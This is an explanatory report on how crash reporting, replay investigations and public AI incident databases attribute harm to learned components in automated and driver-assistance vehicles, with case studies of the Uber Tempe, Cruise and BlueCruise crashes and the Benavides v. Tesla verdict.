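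For Level 2 systems, the main crashes that no longer have to be reported are those that disable a car without deploying an air bag, sending anyone to hospital or striking a vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that the government should be strengthening the programme. Because of the change, a fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would not show that the systems had become safer.

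### How long the order will last

The current order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it should expire in April 2028. A note by the law firm Honigman gives the expiry date as April 2026, but it describes the previous version of the order, which had a one-day deadline.

The order also needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get permission from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect this kind of information. Nobody has to respond to a collection without a valid control number. The budget office last gave permission in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA first asked for an "extension", but by late May 2026 it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the old approval had lapsed. It requested three more years and invited another 30 days of comments. As of that notice, the budget office had not yet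 decided.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. When Honigman wrote its note, the agency expected to publish a proposal that November. It was considering whether to cover more kinds of incident and require companies to disclose their fleet sizes and miles driven. In May 2026 the rule was still only planned. NHTSA had meanwhile refused to add mileage to the existing order, saying that the order is an early warning mechanism and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

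### How many reports there are, and what they count

The agency expects reports of about 3,704 Level 2 crashes and 5,425 ADS crashes in each year of the renewal. Of the ADS crashes, 2,810 would need a five-day report and 2,615 a monthly one. Updates bring the expected total to 9,574 filings a year. The agency made these forecasts to estimate the paperwork, though it adds that the Level 2 figure is consistent with what it has received under the new rules.

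*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, a NHTSA presentation (Espeland, 2026), counted 1,493 unique crashes in the four years from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a Level 4 or 5 system, which doesn't need a human ready to take over, was engaged. The agency now expects more than three times that many ADS crashes every year. Larger fleets could explain much of the increase, but the forecast also covers Level 3 systems, which do need such a human, and only Espeland's count comes from reviewed records. The presentation sorts the crashes by type and by what the vehicle was doing beforehand, such as stopping or turning, and explicitly makes no safety claims.

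NHTSA attaches several warnings to the public data. One crash can appear more than once if the agency can't match the reports to each other. Companies whose cars transmit detailed data learn of more crashes, so they may report more. The agency also does not adjust the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive.

Some entries also describe the wrong kind of system. NHTSA explains that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes filed Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, and that it is working with them to correct this. The error affects attribution because the label implies what the human was supposed to be doing. A reader who finds a robotaxi crash filed under Level 2 will assume that a driver was supposed to be watching the road, and may conclude that the driver wasn't. The label also determines which crashes a company must report, so if a company wrongly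 treats an ADS as Level 2, the system's minor crashes will never reach the database.

Even correct labels can be misread. The agency used to sort crashes in its charts by whether the car had an ADS, but it now sorts them by which system was engaged. A crash in which the driver of an ADS-equipped car was using only a Level 2 feature would therefore have moved from one chart to the other. Under the earlier field definitions, companies entered the highest level of automation engaged at any time in the 30-second window, so a crash would count as an ADS crash even if the car had dropped from an ADS to driver assistance 20 seconds before impact. If the company doesn't know which system was on, the crash goes into a third file and does not appear in the charts.

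### What redaction hides

Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), and the narrative. For the first two, ticking a box hides the whole answer. For the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it wants to hide, and the public version shows a redaction notice in their place. The company must also send a letter justifying the request. The information stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request, so a redaction doesn't necessarily mean the agency agreed that the information is confidential.

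These three fields would help most in determining the cause of a crash. Without the software version, outsiders can't see whether a group of crashes began with a particular update, or compare a release with the one before it. Without the design domain, they can't tell whether the system failed in conditions it was built for or was running outside them. The narrative matters most, because it may be the only place where a company explains why the car braked or mentions that the driver had just taken over.

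With the whole narrative redacted, the crash at the red light and the crash of the car that stopped for a shadow look the same, because the remaining fields show only a stopped car with damage at the rear. A reader will probably guess that the driving software did not contribute to either crash, which is correct for the first but wrong for the second.

A police report can sometimes supply the missing information, but the public data make it hard to find the right one. To protect people's privacy, NHTSA removes the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, gives only the month and year of the crash, and may also remove the address. The agency sees the full reports, but federal law prevents it from sharing the confidential parts with state governments.

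### The 2026 dispute

When NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order, commenters disagreed about whether it collects too much or too little. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, objected to continuing the order in its current form. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, supported the renewal but wanted less secrecy and a stricter duty to find out about crashes.

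The Alliance mainly asked for an end to reporting for Level 2 systems, on the grounds that the driver must stay attentive and in control. It also said the workload was growing. Roughly half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with hands-on Level 2 assistance, and manufacturers have to review every crash they hear about to see whether they must report it. NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report leaves out the time they spend reviewing crashes that they don't have to report. To show the scale, the Alliance cited about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under the early warning rules between 2018 and 2022. That figure includes vehicles without driver assistance, and the Alliance did not estimate how many extra hours the order requires, so the burden is plausible but hard to judge.

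Its argument that NHTSA could rely on other sources is weaker. The early warning reports don't identify vehicles with Level 2 systems, which is one of the reasons the agency gave for needing the order. The driver's duty to supervise doesn't rule out the software as a cause, since the software and the driver's inattention can both be but-for causes of the same crash.

The Alliance also wanted to replace the 30-second window with five seconds, citing an international regulation on driver assistance. A car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres in that time. The shorter window would exclude many crashes in which the system played no part in the outcome, but it would also exclude a crash in which the system handed control to an unprepared driver ten seconds before impact. Since reports are meant to be a starting point for investigators, the longer window seems the better choice. Irrelevant reports take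 some time to read, but that is better than missing a relevant crash that nobody may ever examine if it goes unreported.

The Alliance was right that the data can't support fair comparisons without the number of vehicles or miles driven. But this could equally be a reason to collect those figures.

Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential, although it accepted that some technical specifications may be trade secrets. It also objected to the definition of notice, which lets a manufacturer avoid reporting crashes it has not heard about, even if it collects data from the same cars for product development. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks after the crash. Consumer Reports wanted companies to be required to detect such crashes if they have the technical ability.

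Consumer Reports also cited its survey of 2,228 US adults, in which 89% wanted companies to report collisions and other safety incidents involving self-driving vehicles. The question was about self-driving vehicles, so the answers are weak evidence of public support for Level 2 reporting, which the Alliance most wanted to end.

NHTSA left the order unchanged. It kept Level 2 reporting because those reports had informed "numerous" investigations, and it kept the 30-second window partly so that new data would remain comparable with old data. It also kept the definition of notice, and it rejected other commenters' suggestions to have the reports independently verified because verification would delay them.

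### California's reports

California runs its own reporting system for automated vehicles. The California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* now shares many column headings with NHTSA's federal form, including the automation system engaged and how the company learned of the crash. It therefore has much the same limits as evidence of what caused a crash.

The state has traditionally also collected disengagement reports from companies that test automated vehicles. A disengagement happens when the system gives up control or a test driver takes over. These reports can capture problems that didn't lead to a crash, which the federal order misses. But a disengagement doesn't establish component error, because a cautious driver may take over when the software was about to do the right thing. There may also have been no harm for the component to contribute to.

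The Alliance wants a national data system that prohibits separate state and local reporting. NHTSA also wants to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules, but for now it only encourages states to align their rules with the federal requirements.

### From crash reports to a recall

Several similar reports can lead NHTSA to ask a company for more information, such as mileage or the timing of traffic signals, and then to open a defect investigation. Staff also look at police reports, news stories and complaints from vehicle owners. If the agency finds a safety defect, the company must remedy it, often through a recall. For software, a recall may mean an over-the-air update. Companies must also report defects they find themselves, so a recall doesn't always start with the agency.

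One recent recall may have depended little on the crash database. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway operations after some of its cars drove through construction zones at speed. If a car does this without hitting anything, Waymo does not have to report it, because the order does not count it as a crash. The same applies to a robotaxi that fails to stop for a school bus, another problem for which Waymo has faced scrutiny. NHTSA declined in May 2026 to add near-misses to the order because of the extra work for companies.

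Claims Journal's account of the recall describes what the cars did but names no component, learned or otherwise. Several faults could produce the same behaviour. The camera network might fail to recognise traffic cones, the map might not show the closure, or a hand-written rule might give the painted lane markings priority over the cones. An engineer would need to know which fault it was to fix it, but the regulator can require a remedy without finding out. Under the order, the whole driving system, including its software, counts as "motor vehicle equipment", so any of these faults could make that equipment defective.

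NHTSA's next set of safety rules may take the same approach. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said it wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and test whether the vehicles meet them. Such a test could show that a car drives badly through roadworks, but engineers would still have to examine its logs and software to find out whether a trained model was the reason.

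## How can an investigation with full records isolate the component at fault?

An investigator with complete logs and a working copy of the software can rerun an accident with one component corrected and see whether the harm still happens. This applies the but-for test directly, whereas someone reading crash reports can only guess. The method works best when people can read what each component receives and produces. It gets harder when the components' errors interact, and even with full records an investigation usually finds several causes.

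### Rerunning an accident with one part corrected

The investigator starts by recovering logs from every device that kept them. The driving computer may have recorded sensor data, detections and planned movements, while the carmaker's own modules recorded speed and braking around the time of the impact. Video and phone records can show what the people involved were doing.

The investigator next puts all of these records on one timeline, which shows what each component received and produced at each moment. The timeline can be enough to establish component error, because the investigator can compare a component's output with what was on the road. It doesn't establish contribution, since the car might have crashed without the error.

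To test whether a component contributed to the harm, the investigator reruns the same version of the software on the recorded inputs. If the outputs don't match the log, something is missing from the record or the test setup is wrong. If they match, the investigator replaces one component's output with a correct one, such as "pedestrian, crossing" in place of "unknown object, stationary", and reruns the rest of the software to see whether the outcome changes.

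This last step needs a simulator. Once the corrected car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have recorded. The simulator has to model the new images, the brakes and the pedestrian's reaction. The result depends more on the simulator as the rerun departs further from what happened.

Researchers have started to automate some of this work. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for analysing the causes of accidents from the recordings that automated vehicles make. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a method that first alters the physical scene to find the object that triggered the accident, then alters the software's settings to find the "misconfiguration" that caused it. Because the second stage searches only configurable settings, it can identify only a setting as the cause. It could reveal a flaw in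 a trained network only indirectly, if changing a setting happened to compensate for the flaw.

### When two errors interact

Correcting one component at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose an automated car two metres wide has to pass slowly through a 2.8-metre gap between a pedestrian on its left and a parked truck on its right. If the car's centre passes 1.4 metres from the pedestrian, it has 40 centimetres to spare on each side.

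A trained network places the pedestrian half a metre too far to the right. Hand-written code then chooses the car's path. The programmer meant to keep the side of the car 40 centimetres from the pedestrian, but mistakenly applied that figure to the car's centre. The centre therefore passes 0.9 metres from her (0.5 plus 0.4), when it needs to be at least one metre away.

| What the investigator corrects | Distance from pedestrian to car's centre | Outcome |
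|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 m | Clips the pedestrian with 10 cm of the car |
| Network only | 0.4 m | Hits the pedestrian with 60 cm of the car |
| Code only | 1.9 m | Misses the pedestrian but scrapes the truck |
| Both | 1.4 m | Passes with 40 cm clear on each side |

Correcting the network alone makes the accident worse, because its error was pushing the car away from the pedestrian and partly offsetting the code's mistake. Correcting the code alone saves the pedestrian, but the car hits and damages the truck. Only the code's mistake therefore passes the but-for test for hitting the pedestrian. Neither error passes the test for hitting anything at all, although correcting both would have prevented any collision.

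An investigator can avoid this mistake by testing every combination of corrections, but the number of runs grows quickly, from four for two components to 1,024 for ten.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, gave an early account of this problem and measured it in a system that captions photographs. The system has three learned components. A detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model writes candidate captions from those words without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the caption that seems to fit best. The researchers paid online workers to correct a component's output, fed the corrections back into the system and had workers judge the new captions.

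| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions (1,000 images) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had expected. Some corrections made captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the new caption mentioned a person, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Nushi and colleagues point out that a correction can make the output worse when engineers have tuned a later component to make up for an earlier one's mistakes.

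A designer can use these percentages to decide what to improve next, but they are averages, so they don't identify the cause of any particular bad caption. The method also uses the workers' corrections to compare each component with a nearly perfect one, which is only one of several reasonable comparisons. It requires intermediate outputs that people can read and correct, such as a list of words. An end-to-end driving model may have few outputs that an investigator could correct this way.

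### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Uber gave the investigators a large set of data and a playback of what the sensors recorded.

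The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
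|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

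At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

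Every classification in the timeline was wrong, which establishes component error. The classifier was probably a learned component, though the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms. But the wrong labels did so much damage because of the rule that discarded her past positions. Software that kept those positions could have detected something moving steadily across the road, even without identifying it. A steady, correct label might also have been enough. The system did not by default predict that people would cross away from a crosswalk, but it could sometimes do so from the speed of an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

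Removing the one-second pause alone would probably have changed little. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed over a second to reach full force. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once within those limits would still have hit the woman at 50 to 55 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and let the braking build up four times as fast. With all three changes and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

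Two companies reran the crash in simulation. Volvo tested its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar could interfere with the radar in Uber's driving system, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

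Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which detected the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't isolate the component at fault, because Uber had by then changed its tracking, path prediction and emergency braking. To learn whether the labels or the discarded positions mattered more, an investigator would have to test each correction separately in the original software.

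The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

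The investigators also asked why the operator was able to stop watching the road. Uber recorded its operators with inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no dedicated safety manager. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its training covered jaywalkers, but the software was not designed to expect them. The NTSB found that Uber had not done enough about "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

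The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. It was more cautious about the software, concluding that switching off Volvo's system and restricting emergency braking "increased the risks" of testing on public roads, but not that either decision caused this death. A reader who saw only the probable cause would not learn about the changing labels, although correcting them might have prevented the crash.

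### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

The Cruise crash involved two harms with different causes. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the root cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the two collided. Exponent attributed the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian to the Nissan, which had launched her into the robotaxi's path. The software then misclassified this second collision as a side impact. The robotaxi therefore pulled over, as it was supposed to after a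 side impact, instead of making an emergency stop.

Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, lists three errors behind the decision to keep moving. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. The part of the software that made the car pull over may therefore have worked as designed on bad information. To find out which errors mattered, an investigator would have to correct them individually and in every combination, which takes eight runs including the original. Even then, the investigator might not have identified a learned component, because either a trained model or a hand-written rule can classify a collision as a side impact.

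The Nissan driver is a but-for cause of everything that followed, because without the first collision the woman would not have been in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi's misclassification is a but-for cause only of the dragging. Comparing the robotaxi with a human is unusually easy here because, according to IoT World Today's account of the findings, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

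Exponent's work deserves some caution because Cruise paid for it. The finding that the car tracked everyone correctly before the first impact helps Cruise, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The findings about the dragging are more convincing because they count against Cruise. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, independently analyzed the crash, but he had to rely mainly on the same published document, whose technical part is redacted. He could therefore assess Exponent's account but not check it against the logs.

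### Causes and percentages

A jury may have to divide responsibility into shares, which accident investigators avoid doing. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

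The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which determined how much of the compensation Tesla had to pay. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the total compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% comes to about $42.6 million, which matches the $19.5 million and $23.1 million that Insurance Journal (2026) reports. McGee's share reduced what Tesla owed even though he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

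Jurors reach figures like 67% and 33% by judging how badly each side behaved, which can include what a company told its customers. The 33% is therefore not a measure of the software's causal contribution, and it doesn't show that a trained model misread the road. No experiment with the logs could produce these figures, because the but-for test doesn't divide causation into shares. One objection that business groups have raised on appeal is that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt "non-standard" features, which is an argument about how companies should design cars.

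The NTSB lists causes without giving each a percentage, and its list can include parties that nobody has sued. In the Tempe case, the agency criticised Arizona for lacking a safety-focused approval process for test vehicles. Such a list is more useful for preventing future crashes, but a court could not work out from it how to divide damages.

The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending as of its latest update on 9 July 2026. That day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about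 $128 million.

In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't settle whether Tesla deserved punishment, because a company could act recklessly and still bear a smaller share of the blame than a driver who acted worse. The court has to look at Tesla's conduct directly, so the foundation's other argument, that this conduct was not reprehensible, is more relevant.

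### What the NTSB found in 2026

The NTSB's recent investigations have often pointed to how drivers and driving software work together. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, one car hit a stationary vehicle at about 75 mph (120 km/h), killing that vehicle's driver. In Philadelphia, another hit stationary vehicles at about 72 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing two people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the software braked before impact.

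Ford's collision avoidance systems did not brake, and the NTSB found that a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed was probably beyond what they could handle. Judged by what they could do, the systems did not fail. They could still count as contributing if they are compared with a car that can brake for stationary vehicles at night, as a newer federal safety standard requires.

The investigators were more critical of the driver monitoring system, which uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. A brief glance at the road reset its timer, so a driver could keep looking back at a screen without triggering an alert. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's infotainment system and looked at the road only briefly. The system also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight, which would have allowed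 the Philadelphia driver to use her phone without a warning. These design weaknesses could contribute to a crash even if every component met its specification.

The people involved were also at fault. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, and the driver of the stationary vehicle in San Antonio was impaired by alcohol. Both Ford drivers relied too much on the automation, though the NTSB was less certain of this for the Philadelphia driver.

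Investigators can also use logs to correct a mistake about whether the software was involved. In June 2026, a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that, according to the NTSB, he had pushed the accelerator to full speed and overridden the software. Anyone who based a database entry on his statement would probably have blamed the wrong component. The crash could still count as one with the system engaged under the federal 30-second rule. The logs don't show why he pressed the pedal, and if he was reacting to something the car did, the software could still have contributed.

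### Where replay breaks down

The company whose product is under suspicion often holds the best logs. Investigators can check some of them against other records. In the Tempe case, the NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's own modules, and the two agreed. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction, and records from the streaming service showed that her phone was playing a show. The NTSB had no similar second source for how Uber's software classified the objects it detected, because Volvo's modules did not record those classifications.

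Outsiders without the power to demand data see only what the company chooses to release. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after the crash that its car had moved forward after hitting the woman. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover those at General Motors.

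Some of the data may never exist, because no federal rule requires cars to record what a Level 2 system was doing. The two Ford investigations had uneven records even though the cars were the same model. In Philadelphia, the NTSB had images from the forward camera for the last seconds before impact. In San Antonio, one set of data sent from the car ended about five and a half minutes before the crash.

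An investigator can check that a simulator reproduces the recorded accident, but no recording exists of what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. A simulator could get the original crash right and still be wrong about how quickly the brakes would have worked or whether the pedestrian would have stepped back. Physical tests can help. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This supports Volvo's simulation, although a closed course with a dummy is simpler than a real road.

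Updates create another problem, because the investigator needs the exact software, maps and settings in use at the time. If the company has kept only a newer model, a rerun can show how that model would have behaved, but not why the old one failed. Updates can also provide evidence, since a repair on the road is a kind of component replacement. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), the agency wants to know whether an earlier software fix worked, because reports of robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses had continued. The continuing violations alone can't show whether Waymo repaired the right component badly or repaired the wrong one.

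## How do public AI incident databases decide that an event counts as an AI incident?

Public AI incident databases rely mostly on news stories and rarely have logs like those from the Tempe crash. They tend to include an event once a source credibly alleges that an AI system played a part in some harm, without requiring proof that a learned component made an error. The databases differ on how closely an event must be connected to AI, and one has language models decide.

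### Four databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, and human editors decide what to do with it. In May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*) but far fewer incidents, because several reports often describe the same event.

AIAAIC stands for AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project about the reputational risks of AI and is now an independent public resource. Through its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites cases "driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms or automation, and reviewers check each one against a user guide.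 The repository had more than 1,000 entries according to an undated description on the research blog beSpacific, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, and may well have grown since.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which scans the news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives no total for incidents and hazards, but reports about 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another, which would be roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

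The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and doesn't decide which events qualify. It uses language models to label the incidents by risk, cause and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of incidents as 1,600. Citing both the AIID and the MIT tracker for the same event means citing one source.

| Database | Where events come from | Who decides | Required link to AI | Size |
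|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and the Collaborative's own searches | Human editors | AI system "implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm | 6,173 reports (May 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Reviewers | "Driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms or automation | Over 1,000 entries (undated) |
| OECD AIM | News articles | Language models | AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | About 10 or 30 new entries a day |
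| MIT tracker | The AIID | The AIID's editors | Same as the AIID | 1,600 incidents |

### How close the link must be

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the system must have played an important role but need not be the sole or dominant cause. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. This is the but-for test with a lower standard of certainty, and editors usually have to apply it using press coverage.

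The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property. The definition doesn't contain the word "alleged", so as written it requires actual harm. But the OECD doesn't verify the news stories used by its incident monitor, AIM, so AIM also records allegations without labelling them as such. The definition also sets no limit on how indirectly an AI system can lead to a harm.

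The AIAAIC repository has the widest scope. It covers events that "relate to" AI, so an event may qualify if AI was involved, even if AI didn't cause anything. It also accepts controversies and plain automation.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a framework for describing AI harm and applied it to AIID incidents. Its rule is stricter. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require that the harm be "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. Other causes can contribute, but the harm must be linked to the AI functionality itself, not just to a product that contains AI. This rule comes closest to requiring a link to the learned component, although CSET lets each user of the framework define AI, and some may include hand-written rules.

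Hoffmann and Frase add a but-for condition: the harm would not have occurred if the system had not been involved "or behaved in a different way". These two comparisons can give different results. In the invented crash with the late camera network, the distracted driver would have hit the pedestrian even without the system, but a faster network would have prevented the collision. The AIID's test has the same ambiguity, since an editor can imagine removing either the whole system or just its "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". If the editor removes the whole system, the crash might not qualify. In practice it would probably be included anyway, because the guide ordinarily treats a collision involving driver assistance as an incident.

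The definitions also differ on how they treat near misses. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The table shows how each set of rules would classify what could happen next.

| After the car runs the light | AIID | OECD AIM | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| It injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident | Harm event |
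| The pedestrian jumps clear | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Near miss |
| Nobody is nearby | Probably an issue | Hazard | Harm issue |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) classes a danger as an "issue" if it has not yet led to an event that qualifies as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such reports that built up because they didn't meet the criteria for incidents. The boundary between issues and incidents is still unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) cites a record about Uber's cars running red lights as an example of near harm.

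For near harm, the AIID also requires that something outside the system prevented the injury. An event counts if a factory robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

### A delivery robot on a railway line

On 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot got stuck on a railway line in Miami. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* reports that it had been there for at least 15 minutes when a train destroyed it. Nobody was injured. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure.

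AIM included the event. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) describes a hardware failure, but gives the "AI system's malfunction" as the direct cause of the harm. That follows only if every part of the robot counts as part of the AI system. A failed wheel motor, for instance, would have stopped a remote-controlled robot in the same place.

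The AI Incident Database (AIID) also lists the case of the robot destroyed by a train, as *Incident 1440*, with "reportedly" in the title. Atherton and McGregor's guide could support either listing the event or leaving it out. It allows an AI system to include mechanical parts and human operators, but requires the AI component to be causally implicated. Imagining the event without the robot doesn't help decide whether the AI component was implicated, because the train would then have had no robot to destroy.

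AIAAIC could easily accept the delivery robot case because it covers automation as well as AI. The MIT tracker would import the case along with the rest of the AI Incident Database (AIID).

CSET's rule would probably exclude it, at least on Coco's account. Hoffmann and Frase exclude a similar event from 2017, when a driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check and the train's AI functionality had nothing to do with the crash. They include Uber's crash in Tempe because the car's model had difficulty classifying a jaywalker as a pedestrian. The AI Incident Database lists the Delhi crash as *Incident 31*, with 29 reports attached. Its one-sentence description gives the cause as "faulty brakes", whereas the metro company blamed its staff. In a news report in the database, a company spokesperson says that staff move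 trains manually in that area.

CSET's rule addresses fault better than the others, but applying it requires better evidence than the databases usually have. Coco's robots have human monitors, and the software chooses where to cross. Even if a hardware failure stranded the robot, a bad route or a slow human response could also have contributed. To exclude the event, an editor would have to take the company's word that the hardware failure was the only cause.

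### From news story to record

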